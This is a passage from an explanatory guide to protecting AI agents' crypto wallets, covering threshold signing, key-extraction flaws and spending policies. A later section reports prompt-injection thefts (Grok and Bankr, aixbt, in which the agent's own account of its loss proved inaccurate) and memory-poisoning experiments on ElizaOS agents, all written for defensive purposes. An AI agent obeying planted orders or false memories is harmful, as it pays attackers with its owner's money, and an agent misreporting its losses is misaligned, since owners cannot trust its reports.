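Adjedj and colleagues report faster times for Fireblocks' own code. With three participants at the 128-bit security level, each needed 13.9 seconds to generate a key and 1.06 seconds to sign on a laptop processor. With two participants, signing took 0.55 seconds. These figures come from the protocol's developers and exclude the computation for the network connections.

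| | CGGMP, 2024 version | DKLs, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Paillier encryption | Oblivious transfer |
| Rounds to sign | 4, of which 3 can happen in advance | 3 |
| Computation | Heavy, because of Paillier and its proofs | Light, mostly hashing |
| Identifies a cheat | Yes, in one variant | Not in the basic version |

Oblivious transfer has traditionally required more data than Paillier, but the proofs used with Paillier also add up, and CGGMP requires 62 kilobytes. *threshold ecdsa learnings*, a talk by Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, notes that identifiable abort is also possible for protocols that stay secure with a single honest party. Identifiable abort matters most when several organizations hold shares. If a company signs with one provider and a signature fails, the company already knows whom to contact, although it may not be able to prove who was at fault.

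The wallet company Utila writes that one protocol is rarely better than the others in every respect. In *Revisiting DKLs Threshold ECDSA* (2026), Asharov, who works at Utila, describes the DKLs protocol as efficient and widely adopted, but finds that some of its original settings need adjusting to reach the intended security. A buyer should therefore ask a provider which protocol it runs and which version.

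### Changing the shares but not the key

If a thief copies server 1's share in January and server 3's in June, the thief has the key, even if the company cleaned up the first server within a day. Share refresh prevents this by giving every server a new share of the same key.

The servers add a line that passes through the origin, such as 11x, to the existing line, 42 + 7x. The new line is 42 + 18x, and the key is still 42 because 11x is 0 at x = 0.

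| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 49 | 56 | 63 |
| Added | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| New share | 60 | 78 | 96 |

Servers 1 and 3 can sign as before. Their weights are still 50 and 48, and their weighted new shares, 90 and 49, add up to 139, which is 42 modulo 97. The thief, who has the share 49 from January and the share 96 from June, gets weighted shares of 25 and 49, which add up to a useless 74. The public key hasn't changed, so customers can keep paying the same address and the company doesn't have to move any money.

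No server should choose 11x alone, because anyone who knows that line can turn an old share into a new one. Each server contributes its own random line through zero, such as 2x, 4x and 5x, which add up to 11x, and sends the others their points as in key generation. The same check confirms that the points fit, and the servers can also confirm that each line starts at zero, which means nobody has shifted the key.

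The old shares don't expire. Two of them from the same period still add up to 42, and the network will accept a signature made with them. Refreshing therefore works only if the servers delete their old shares, including any copies in backups. It also doesn't help if a thief already has two shares from before the change, because the thief can compute the key.

### How multi-signature accounts differ

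The Bybit account described earlier also required several people to sign, but it was a multi-signature account. *Secure Two-party Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues) describes this arrangement, in which each party has its own key pair and makes its own signature. The network, or a program on it, has all the public keys and counts the valid signatures. Threshold signing uses one public key and produces one signature, and the counting happens off the network.

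Threshold signing works wherever an ordinary signature does. A server that accepts one login key, or an update program that trusts one publisher, needs no changes. On a blockchain, one signature usually costs less in fees than three. The company can also replace one of the servers that hold key shares without making a transaction or changing its address, and outsiders can't see how many of these servers it has.

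This privacy makes threshold signing harder to audit. Anyone can look up a multi-signature account and confirm that it requires, say, three of five keys, and the signatures show which three approved a payment. A threshold signature shows neither, so customers have to trust the company about the number of servers, and the company needs good logs to find out which servers signed. Multi-signature accounts also use simpler cryptography, in which each party can sign alone with well-tested software.

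The two can work together, because one of the keys in a multi-signature account can itself be a threshold key.

### Where standardization stands

NIST has not yet published a standard for threshold signing. Threshold signatures can follow its *Digital Signature Standard* because they look the same as any others, but that standard does not cover the protocol that several servers use to produce them. RFC 9591, which the Internet Research Task Force published for information, is not an official internet standard either.

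In January 2026 NIST published the final version of a call for threshold schemes, and by mid-October teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds, including proposals for FROST, CGGMP and DKLs. The next step is full submissions, with detailed specifications, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks. A period of public analysis will then lead to a report, which may include recommendations for future processes (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). A formal standard could therefore be years away.

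The field is still changing. NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the program for the second round in July, includes two ECDSA protocols, Trout++ and Twig, that need only two rounds to sign. A third, KU, can prepare a presignature in 1.3 milliseconds on average and use it with any key, which would suit a provider with millions of wallets. KU assumes that most of the servers are honest, whereas CGGMP and DKLs can stay secure with only one honest participant. Another team proposed a variant of FROST because, according to the team, recent work has shown that the original is hard to prove secure under standard assumptions against an attacker who chooses which servers to corrupt during signing.

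A provider whose protocol is on NIST's list can truthfully advertise that NIST is considering it, but cannot yet claim NIST's approval. One listed proposal, TALUS, which is for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, had to change after other researchers published an attack that recovered the key from an earlier version.

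## Who should hold the shares, and how sharing fails

In a two-of-three arrangement, anyone who gets two shares has the key. Choosing the three holders is therefore the main decision, and even a good protocol can't make up for choosing them badly.

Suppose the company with the hosting invoice puts one share on the agent's host and another on a policy server, a separate computer that checks each payment against the company's rules before helping to sign it. The owner keeps the third share on their own device.

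### What each pair can do

| Pair | What it can do without the third holder | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and policy server | Pay suppliers while the owner is asleep | Someone who controls both can empty the account |
| Agent and owner | Pay when the policy server is down or its operator has closed | No rules apply |
| Policy server and owner | Move the money when the agent's host has failed or an intruder controls it | An operator that also stores the owner's share can spend alone |

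The network can't distinguish signatures made by the three pairs, so an ordinary account can't limit one pair to 500 dollars and leave another unlimited. The 500-dollar limit exists only because the policy server won't help sign larger payments, and the agent and the owner can sign for any amount without it.

The owner's share therefore needs the most careful protection. If the owner saves it on the laptop that runs the agent, malware on that laptop gets two shares and can bypass the policy server. The company should also avoid using one supplier for both the agent's hosting and the policy server, because that supplier's staff may be able to reach both shares.

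### Guardian Wallet and other allocations

*Guardian* (2026) presents Guardian Wallet, an open-source design with nearly the same three holders: the agent, a "governor" that enforces the policy, and the human, called the "sovereign". Any two can sign, with one pair for normal operation, one for manual override and one for emergency bypass. Judging by these names, the agent and the governor probably sign normal payments, and the agent and the sovereign probably sign in an emergency.

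The governor "releases" its share only after the policy checks pass. "Releases" should mean that the governor uses its share to help compute the signature without giving the share to the agent, because an agent that received it could ignore the policy from then on.

The software library *mpc-wallet-core 0.1.0* divides the roles differently, among an AI assistant that starts transactions, a user who is the main approver and a recovery guardian who is the backup approver. If the assistant and the user sign together, the user has to approve every payment, which takes as long as it would with a hardware wallet.

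Reis and Santos describe a system in which the agent holds no share. It uses an authentication key to request signatures from a network of nodes, and the owner limits the amounts, addresses, times and blockchains. A thief who breaks into the agent's host therefore can't steal a share. However, enough of the nodes could sign together without the agent or the owner, so the owner has to trust them not to collude. If the agent and the owner each hold one of three shares, the third holder can't sign alone.

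### When a provider runs some of the servers

Vendors often call threshold signing "MPC" (multi-party computation), the general term for calculating with secrets that several parties keep from each other. A buyer can't tell from that label who the parties are. Circle's *Key management* describes two-of-two wallets for developers in which Circle can run both nodes, the developer can run both, or each can run one.

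If Circle runs both nodes, an intruder has to break into two machines, but the developer still has to trust Circle. If the developer runs both, Circle can't refuse a payment, but one of the developer's own administrators may be able to reach both shares. If each side runs one node, neither can sign alone, but either can block every payment.

Cobo, another wallet company, calls its wallet for agents non-custodial because, according to its *MPC model*, Cobo can't act without the customer's share. That is a technical description, and regulators have their own tests for custody.

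The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers US rules against money laundering, addressed a similar case in guidance issued in May 2019. Under this guidance, a provider is not a money transmitter if it only adds a second key to the owner's key in a wallet the owner controls. If the provider keeps the customer's money as an entry in its own accounts, or has total independent control of it, it is a money transmitter and has to register and run an anti-money-laundering program.

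FinCEN wrote this about multi-signature wallets, so applying it to shares of one key is an analogy. A provider resembles the exempt case if it holds one of two necessary shares, but not if it can use both without the customer. State licensing laws may lead to a different answer. The European Union's MiCA regulation defines custody as keeping or controlling clients' crypto-assets or the means of access to them, such as private keys. It is debatable whether a share that can't sign alone is a "means of access", so a provider should get legal advice before advertising itself as non-custodial.

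### How long signing takes

*Guardian* reports a median of 1.1 seconds to sign with CGGMP, plus less than 2 milliseconds to check the policy. Generating a key took 1 second, using auxiliary data that the software had computed in advance. In CGGMP, this data includes the large primes for Paillier encryption, which take time to find, so creating a new wallet without precomputed data would take longer.

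*Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), from the wallet company MetaMask, reports much slower signing, at 4 to 5 seconds when five nodes hold the key, even with the 2019 version of DKLs.

The comparison doesn't show that CGGMP is four times as fast as DKLs. Guardian's developers ran their test on "localhost", so the messages never left one computer. Real holders should be in different places, and if messages take 0.1 seconds to cross the internet in each of four rounds, the network adds 0.4 seconds. Guardian also needs only two signers, who form one pair. If all five of MetaMask's nodes take part, they form ten pairs, and many ECDSA protocols run a separate multiplication for each pair. MetaMask doesn't describe its hardware or network, and it gives its figure to explain why it chose an enclave instead.

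Preparation can also make signing faster. metachris.dev's *Securing private keys with a high-performance, threshold signature-based protocol* summarizes a 2021 design by Robert Annessi and Ethan Fast for the exchange Nash. A client and a server do most of the work in advance, then complete each signature with a single message. This last step takes about 4 milliseconds plus the network delay.

For most agents, even 5 seconds is fast enough. An agent that pays every 10 seconds could keep up, and a 30-second price quote would still be valid. A trading agent that competes with other traders for the same price might lose the trade, which is a good reason to consider an enclave.

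### A co-signer that approves everything

Suppose the company sets up the policy server in a hurry and lets it co-sign every request from the agent. A thief who finds the agent's share in an old backup still can't sign, because the policy server won't co-sign without the agent's login, so the company has time to refresh the shares.

The same server does not protect against a false invoice. If the invoice deceives the agent, the agent requests a payment to the wrong address with its real share and login, and the server co-signs. An intruder who controls the agent's host can get the server to co-sign too, because the share and login are both there.

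To stop this payment, the server needs a list of suppliers' addresses that only the owner can change. If the agent can add suppliers to the list, someone could use a second false invoice to trick it into adding a fraudulent one.

### Agreement among copies of an agent

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, has the agents check one another. The user splits the key and sends each share to a different server, which runs its own copy of the agent. The copies use a consensus procedure to agree on a transaction before their servers sign it together. The proposal is meant for servers the user doesn't trust, and it protects the key as long as most of them remain secure.

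Giving key shares to three copies of an agent on separate servers is a good defense against a hacked server. If an intruder on one server requests a payment to their own address, the other two copies are unlikely to approve it. This setup costs three times as much to run, and copies of a language model may give different answers to the same question, so the software has to settle on one exact transaction.

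Requiring two of three copies of an agent to sign gives much less protection against a mistake that all the copies make. They run the same model with the same instructions and read the same invoice, so a sentence that leads one to approve a false invoice is likely to have the same effect on the others. Suppose each copy approves a certain kind of false invoice 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would approve it about 0.7 percent of the time. If all three always make the same decision, the rate stays at 5 percent despite the expense of two extra copies.

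Models from different developers would make the same mistake less often, but they could all still accept a convincing invoice with a false address. A short program that compares the address with a saved list costs less to run, and it can't follow instructions hidden in an email because it never reads the email.

The same forum post also suggests having the owner's device sign only after it receives a mathematical proof that the agreed agent code produced the transaction. Like an enclave's attestation, this would catch a server that had changed the code but not an unmodified agent that acted on the false invoice.

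### When one accident exposes two shares

The protection from sharing depends on how likely two shares are to be compromised together. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing any given share in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two of three shares is about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single key. The calculation is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two shares, plus 0.01³ for all three.

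Now suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance of an event that exposes all the shares at once, such as someone taking over a cloud account that runs every server, or a malicious update from a supplier whose software every holder uses. The total risk rises to 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.03, or about 0.53 percent. Sharing then roughly halves the risk, instead of reducing it by a factor of more than 30.

The same arithmetic applies to lost shares. A two-of-three wallet becomes unusable after two shares are lost, and a two-of-two wallet after just one.

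| Arrangement | Theft | Theft with 0.5% common cause | Loss | Loss with 0.5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, no backup | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.99% | 2.48% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.50% | 0.001% | 0.50% |

The percentages are invented, and real ones would differ from holder to holder. An agent's host, which reads email and runs outside code, is probably easier to break into than a device in the owner's safe. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Once most of the risk comes from the common cause, adding two more holders or refreshing the shares every month hardly changes the total risk. Moving one share to a different cloud company, with a different administrator, could reduce it far more.

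A two-of-two wallet without backups is about twice as likely to become unusable as a single key. Backing up each share fixes this, but every copy is another thing to steal. If the company loses one of three shares, it should have the other two holders issue a new set promptly, because losing another before then would lock the account.

Holding all the shares in-house makes it more likely that a single failure will expose several of them. Agentokratia (2026), the company behind Guardian Wallet, advertises that the customer holds all three shares, in three locations. The claim comes from a comparison written by its founder, who tells readers to assume bias. This arrangement appeals to companies that don't want to depend on a provider. But if such a company runs the agent and the policy server on one rented machine and saves the owner's share there as a backup, a single stolen administrator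 password exposes the key.

### BitForge: a missing check on an encryption key

A flaw in the signing software may let one dishonest holder extract the other holders' shares. In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks disclosed a group of these flaws, called BitForge. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024) describe them in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, along with a related attack on BitGo, a large custody company, that they had disclosed in March 2023.

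The most widespread flaw affected GG18 and GG20, the protocols by Gennaro and Goldfeder from which CGGMP developed. Each party sends the others a Paillier public key, which should be the product of two large primes. The affected software didn't require proof of this, so an attacker could send a number with 16 small factors. Each signature then revealed the remainder when the victim's secret is divided by one of those factors.

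A few remainders are enough to identify a number. Server 1's share in the earlier example, 49, is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 1, 4 and 0 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. According to mpcsec, an online catalogue of flaws in this kind of software, each small factor was about 2^16, so 16 remainders were enough to identify a 256-bit share.

| Affected software | What was missing | Signatures needed | Visible failures |
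|---|---|---|---|
| GG18 and GG20, newer settings | Proof that the Paillier key is well formed | 16 | No |
| GG18 and GG20, older settings | The same proof | About 1 million for each other party | Yes |
| Programs using Lindell17, a two-party protocol | A stop after a failed signature | 256 | Yes |
| BitGo's own protocol | All zero-knowledge proofs | 1 | No |

The Lindell17 paper tells the parties to stop after an invalid signature, but the programs continued, and each attempt revealed one bit of the key. Makriyannis and colleagues point out that if the programs did stop, one corrupted message could permanently lock a wallet. They recommend an extra proof instead.

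These attacks were practical. Using their own accounts with the wallet company ZenGo and with BitGo, the researchers extracted ZenGo's share after 256 signatures and BitGo's after one.

Such attacks are easier against an agent than against a person, because an agent signs more often. At one payment every ten seconds, it produces 16 signatures in under three minutes, 256 in 43 minutes and a million in 116 days. The policy server's limits wouldn't help, since the share leaks during small, permitted payments. With GG18 and GG20, though, the attacker has to get the bad Paillier key accepted when the parties create or renew their shares, so an intruder who breaks in later may have to wait for the next renewal.

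The remedy for GG18 and GG20 is a zero-knowledge proof that the Paillier key has exactly two suitable prime factors and no small ones. According to mpcsec, version 2.0.0 of tss-lib, a widely copied library from Binance's BNB Chain, added the necessary proofs. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2023 that three major wallet makers, including Binance, had installed fixes. Other projects had to repair their own copies of tss-lib. Trail of Bits' *Thesis tss lib BitForge Remediation Summary Report* (2023) covers one such repair, by the company Thesis, to both key generation and share refresh. The researchers considered BitGo's protocol beyond repair and report that the company quickly abandoned it.

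### TSSHOCK: three ways to forge one proof

The security company Verichains disclosed another set of attacks, TSSHOCK, in the same year. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* that each party publishes three numbers during key generation, which the others later use to prove that their encrypted values are in range. If an attacker deliberately chooses bad numbers, these proofs reveal the other parties' secrets. A separate proof is supposed to prevent this, but flawed implementations let attackers forge it.

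Some programs joined numbers into one string before hashing them, without recording where each number ended. "1, 23" and "12, 3" both become "123", so different lists can have the same hash. tss-lib put a dollar sign between the numbers, but an attacker could include one inside a number. Recording each number's length fixes this.

Other programs skipped repetitions that the proof needs. The proof is a series of yes-or-no challenges, and a forger has an even chance of guessing each one. Nguyen and colleagues call for at least 80 repetitions, which leaves a forger at most one chance in 2^80. Multichain, a service for moving coins between blockchains, had cut the repetitions in its copy of tss-lib from 128 to 1, according to mpcsec. Software from Axelar, ING Bank and ZenGo replaced the many small challenges with a single large one, but an attacker could defeat that too.

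Nguyen and colleagues list nine affected projects, including tss-lib and THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. Most attacks needed only one dishonest party and one signature, but Axelar's and ING's software took two signatures, and ZenGo's took two dishonest parties. These figures assume the attacker can perform about 2^64 operations, which is expensive but possible. Verichains notes that most of the programs it examined were vulnerable despite several security audits, so an old audit report is weak evidence that a library is safe.

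### Flaws since 2023

Choosing a newer protocol reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In November 2025, *CVE-2025-66016*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reported a critical flaw in a CGGMP library that let one dishonest signer rebuild the whole key. Varlakov writes in *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, published for the wallet company Dfns, that the 2021 CGGMP paper's instructions left out a check that its security proof relied on. The programmers had followed the paper, so the library lacked the check until version 0.6.3.

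Varlakov describes a second flaw, which affects anyone who prepares presignatures for a busy agent. If the signers see only a transaction's digest, an attacker who knows the public part of a presignature can request a signature on a carefully chosen digest and convert it into a valid signature on another transaction. Version 0.7 of the library blocks this combination of presignatures and digest-only signing, but version 0.6.3 does not. A policy server already needs the full transaction to check the payee, so it should compute the digest itself.

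Protocols without Paillier encryption have had problems too. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest party makes some signing attempts fail and learns secret bits by seeing which attempts fail. The software can prevent this by excluding a party that causes such failures. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One Robust ECDSA* (2026) reports that a February 2026 audit of another ECDSA library found ten issues, two of them serious because they could reveal the key when enough signers took part.

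On May 15, 2026, an attacker stole about $10 million from one of THORChain's vaults. THORChain attributes the theft to a cryptographic attack on its GG20 signing process that combined three minor flaws, all present since its early use of the protocol. Peterson (2026) reports in *One bad node* that THORChain used an old copy of tss-lib without fixes that had existed for nearly three years. A researcher known as Banteg reproduced a likely method but cautioned that this didn't prove the thief had used it. Still, the case is good evidence that a published fix doesn't protect a vault until the operator installs it. A buyer should ask a provider when it last updated its signing library and who tracks new flaws.

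Chainflip, another exchange network, lost about $12 million in a larger theft, which *Chainflip Hack* (Stone, 2026) dates to November 21, 2026. According to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, the thief had a valid signature from a vault that needed 100 of 150 validators, and the network changed the key every three days. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the details. Someone is unlikely to have broken into 100 separately run machines within three days, so a flaw common to all of them seems more likely.

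For a wallet it can't afford to lose, a company can use a multi-signature account that requires both a threshold key and a key in a hardware wallet. A flaw in the threshold library would then expose only one of the two keys.

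## Limiting what a valid signature can do

Threshold signing and isolated hardware protect the key but don't stop a bad payment that the agent itself requests. At least one agent's wallet has lost a large sum this way.

### A public reply that became a payment order

Bankr is a trading service that takes orders in plain language, some of them posted publicly on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok's public replies could therefore work as payment orders, although nobody at xAI managed the wallet.

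On May 4, 2026, Bankr reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet. The attacker who received them had posted a payment instruction in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and posted the result in plain English, with a tag that alerted Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and made the transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

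Translating a message is ordinary work for a chatbot. Bankr made the expensive mistake by letting one model's public text authorize a payment by another system.

A Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet had expanded what the wallet could do. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the token there before the theft, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it to Grok. If the second account is right, a stranger could loosen the limits on the wallet by sending it a token.

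An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent one model's output from serving as orders to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and added a stronger one after the theft. 0xDeployer also pointed owners to existing settings, including one that turns off orders from X replies. A list of permitted recipients would probably have stopped the transfer regardless of Grok's reply. Bankr's documentation describes such a list, according to CryptoSlate.

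The attacker returned about 80 percent of the money. 0xDeployer said he would discuss the remaining 20 percent with the token's community.

### Two thefts with uncertain causes

On May 19, 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse everyone (Bitcoinist, 2026). The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at at least $170,000. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

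The cause of the theft is unknown. Yu Xian attributed it to the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, which would make it a repeat of the earlier case. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's own bot for this explanation, and that is weak evidence about a break-in. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, so he suspected that the attacker had reached the private keys some other way. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets and create new seed phrases, which is the right advice after a key leak, but a careful company might give it anyway.

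There are also two versions of an earlier theft from aixbt, an automated account that trades cryptocurrency and posts about it. In March 2025 it lost about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, and put the loss at only 30 ether. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that a team member denied anyone had tricked the model. In the team's version, an intruder got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer.

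The team had a product to defend, but its version is more believable because the agent dropped its own story after the team spoke. In either version, the thief didn't need the key. A limit of 1 ether a day would have prevented most of the loss, unless the thief could also raise the limit from the dashboard.

### Experiments with false memories

Isolating the key does not help if someone changes the agent's memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, so the model can request a payment but cannot leak the key.

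In the first test, the researchers connected an agent to X and gave it a wallet. A reply on X asked for 0.001 ether, and the agent sent it, first on the Sepolia test network and then with real money on Ethereum. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to obey it stopped this simple attack.

It did not stop a second attack, on the agent's memory. ElizaOS stores conversations from all users and platforms in one database and puts old entries back into the model's context window. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message with false history hidden inside it. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end, but saved the whole message. When a user later asked the agent on X to send ether, it sent the money to the researchers' address.

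Patlan and colleagues built a test called CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as reading past transactions and then making a transfer, and 564 attacks on them. The attacker's instruction appears either in data the agent looks up or in a summary of the agent's past work. The researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each with three sets of standing instructions. Two of these sets warned the model about attacks or told it to ask before paying.

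Instructions in outside data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories still worked 55.1 percent of the time on the most advanced model. Telling the agent to ask the user for confirmation did little because the agent would ask but still fill in the attacker's address, as d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*.

Further training helped much more. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained false memories. The attack success rate fell from 85.1 percent (103 of 121) to 1.7 percent (2 of 121). The tasks were all single-step, so the result may not carry over to longer work.

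The 55.1 percent figure also leaves out the chance that the attacker fails to get the false memory stored, because CrAIBench puts the memory directly in front of the model. The models it tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) covers the whole sequence, from a malicious email to a changed decision in a later session. Every model and agent framework in the study stored hidden memories at a noticeable rate, and defenses reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

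*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) shows how much a model's attack results depend on the test. Its October 2026 screening ran 21 leading models ten times each, with no malicious document for the agent to find. None carried out the attack, although three OpenAI models saved something to memory in every run. When malicious documents were present, the four Gemini models from the screening leaked data in anywhere from one to all ten of their ten runs. A buyer who sees "0 percent" in a vendor's test should therefore ask what the attacker could do in that test.

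An enclave doesn't solve this problem either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes detecting corrupted memory as a field-wide challenge that cryptography cannot inherently solve. The enclave's operator may even be able to restore an earlier state, erasing what the agent has learned since.

### What a signing policy contains

A signing policy is a set of rules that some program other than the agent checks before it produces or accepts a signature. The company with the hosting invoice could use these:

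| Rule | The company's setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | $300 | A thief makes many smaller payments |
| Amount per period | $500 a day | A theft continues for days |
| Recipients | Five suppliers' addresses | A real supplier overcharges |
| Contract functions | USDC transfers only | The agent can't do unforeseen work |
| Expiry | 30 days | A theft happens before then |
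| Simulation | Reject unexpected changes | Conditions change before the payment executes |
| Human approval | Larger payments and new suppliers | The owner approves without reading |

The list of allowed recipients is the best protection against a false invoice, but it's easy to set up wrongly. The recipient field of a USDC payment holds the address of the USDC contract, so a rule that checks only that field will permit USDC payments to anybody. The checking program has to decode the transaction data and compare the payee with the list.

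It also has to check which function the transaction calls. The company's agent needs the USDC program's transfer function but not the one that grants approvals. Allowing only a short list of functions is safer than blocking known dangerous ones, because the owner can't know every function in every program.

Patlan and colleagues point out that a fixed list of addresses is cumbersome for a user who often pays new ones, and useless once an attacker can edit it. The inconvenience is minor for a company with five suppliers, but an agent that buys data from a different website every hour would need another rule, such as a very low daily spending limit.

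Simulation means running the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state to check the result before signing. If the agent proposes to pay 200 USDC, the company's USDC balance should fall by 200, and none of its other balances or permissions should change except to pay the fee. According to Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* (2026), a vendor's article, MetaMask's wallet for agents simulates every transaction and also checks it against known malicious programs. A malicious program may still produce a different result when the real transaction runs, so a smart account can repeat the comparison during that transaction and cancel it if the result is wrong.

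Human approval should depend on the running total as well as the size of a single payment. If only payments above $300 need the owner's approval, a thief can make a hundred payments of $299 without it. With the company's daily cap of $500, the thief would need the owner's approval for the second payment in a day.

### Who enforces the policy

The agent shouldn't enforce these rules, because anyone who can manipulate its context window could make it ignore them. Usually the signer or the account enforces them instead.

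In the first design, the signer checks the policy before it computes a signature, as the enclave and the policy server described earlier do. The blockchain does not enforce the policy, so the limits no longer apply if a thief copies the key or gets another signer with the same key to sign.

In the second design, the money is in a smart account, a program on the blockchain that checks payments against the owner's rules. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such accounts, the agent signs a request called a user operation. A server called a bundler packs several of these requests into one transaction and sends it to a shared program, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the account's validation function, which checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the EntryPoint calls the account again to carry out the payment. The account can enforce the rules in either step, and a payment that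 breaks them fails.

The agent signs with a session key, which the account accepts only within stated limits and only until the key expires or the owner revokes it. The company could generate one on the agent's host and register it for USDC transfers to five addresses, up to $500 a day, for 30 days. A thief who copies the session key gets exactly those rights. The owner has full control of the account through a separate key, which can stay in a hardware wallet because the agent never needs it.

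Delegations are a more flexible version of the same idea. ERC-7710 defines how one account can give another limited authority to act for it. Typically, the owner signs a statement of who may act and on what conditions, and the agent submits it to a program called a delegation manager, which checks the conditions and has the owner's account execute the call. ERC-7715 covers the earlier step, where an application requests a permission from the owner's wallet, such as "up to 500 USDC a day until Friday", and the owner decides whether to grant it.

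| | Rules in the signer | Rules in the smart account |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the agent's key | No limits apply | The limits still apply |
| Thief gets the owner's key or administrator login | Can change the rules | Can change the rules |
| Networks | Any | Only those that run such programs |
| Information the rules can use | Invoices, prices, the time of day | Mainly what is on the blockchain |
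| Cost of each check | Almost nothing | Network fees |
| Who can verify the rules | The signer's operator, or holders of an attestation | Anyone |
| A bug in the rules | The operator can fix it quickly | May expose the funds until the owner replaces the program |

According to Spark's article, smart accounts work only on Ethereum-compatible networks and take considerable engineering to configure. Spark sells a competing design, but both points are fair for a small company. Rules in the signer are enough for a few hundred dollars. With a larger balance, it makes sense to add a smart account to enforce the daily cap, so that a flaw in the signer doesn't cost more than the cap allows.

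A newer proposal, ERC-8196, would standardize policies for agents. Each policy would have to list permitted actions and programs, a maximum value per transaction, and start and end times. A daily maximum would be optional. The owner could revoke a policy. The account would have to check that the agent is registered under another proposal, ERC-8004, and has a low enough risk score under a third, ERC-8126.

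ERC-8196 is not a settled standard. In June 2026 its text still listed open questions, including how to store the audit trail cheaply and how to contain an agent that breaks its policy. Before building on it, developers should check its status on the standards site, where statuses run from "draft" to "final". Despite its name, the field "minVerificationScore" sets a maximum risk score, and the account must reject any agent that scores higher.

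### How much a thief can take

With a spending cap, an owner can work out the largest possible loss in advance. Suppose the cap is C per window W (for example, $500 per day), and T is the time from the start of the theft until the owner ends the agent's authority. Then

loss ≤ C × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the account holds less than this, the loss is at most the balance, including any money that arrives before the owner acts.

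The "plus one" accounts for a theft that begins late in one window and continues into others. Suppose the company's counter resets at midnight, a thief takes over at 11 p.m. on Monday, and the company revokes the authority at 11 p.m. on Thursday. In those three days, the thief can spend $500 in the last hour of Monday and $500 on each of the next three days, for a total of $2,000.

The formula holds for any starting time. A theft that touches n windows spans all n − 2 middle windows and part of the first and last, so T is longer than (n − 2) × W. That means n is at most T/W, rounded up, plus one. The thief can spend at most C in each window.

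A rolling cap, which counts the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day, removes the extra window, so the thief can take at most $1,500 in three days. But the program has to store the time of each payment, which costs more in blockchain fees than storing one daily total.

The length of the window matters more than it may seem. These three caps allow the same average spending:

| Cap | Revoked after 1 hour | Revoked after 3 days |
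|---|---|---|
| $3,500 a week | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| $500 a day | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $125 every six hours | $250 | $1,625 |

With a weekly cap, the company gains nothing by reacting quickly, because the thief can take two weeks' allowance around midnight on Sunday. The six-hour cap protects best against theft but would block the 200 USDC hosting invoice. The daily cap is a reasonable compromise, and the owner can approve an occasional larger bill by hand.

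T is measured from when the thief gains control, not from when the owner notices. If the company checks its payments only once a week, it should set T to seven days and expect to lose up to $4,000. It should also multiply this bound by the number of agents that one attack could reach. If twenty agents each have a cap of $500 a day and all read the same poisoned document, the three-day bound is $40,000, so the account should also have a cap on their combined spending.

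### What breaks the bound

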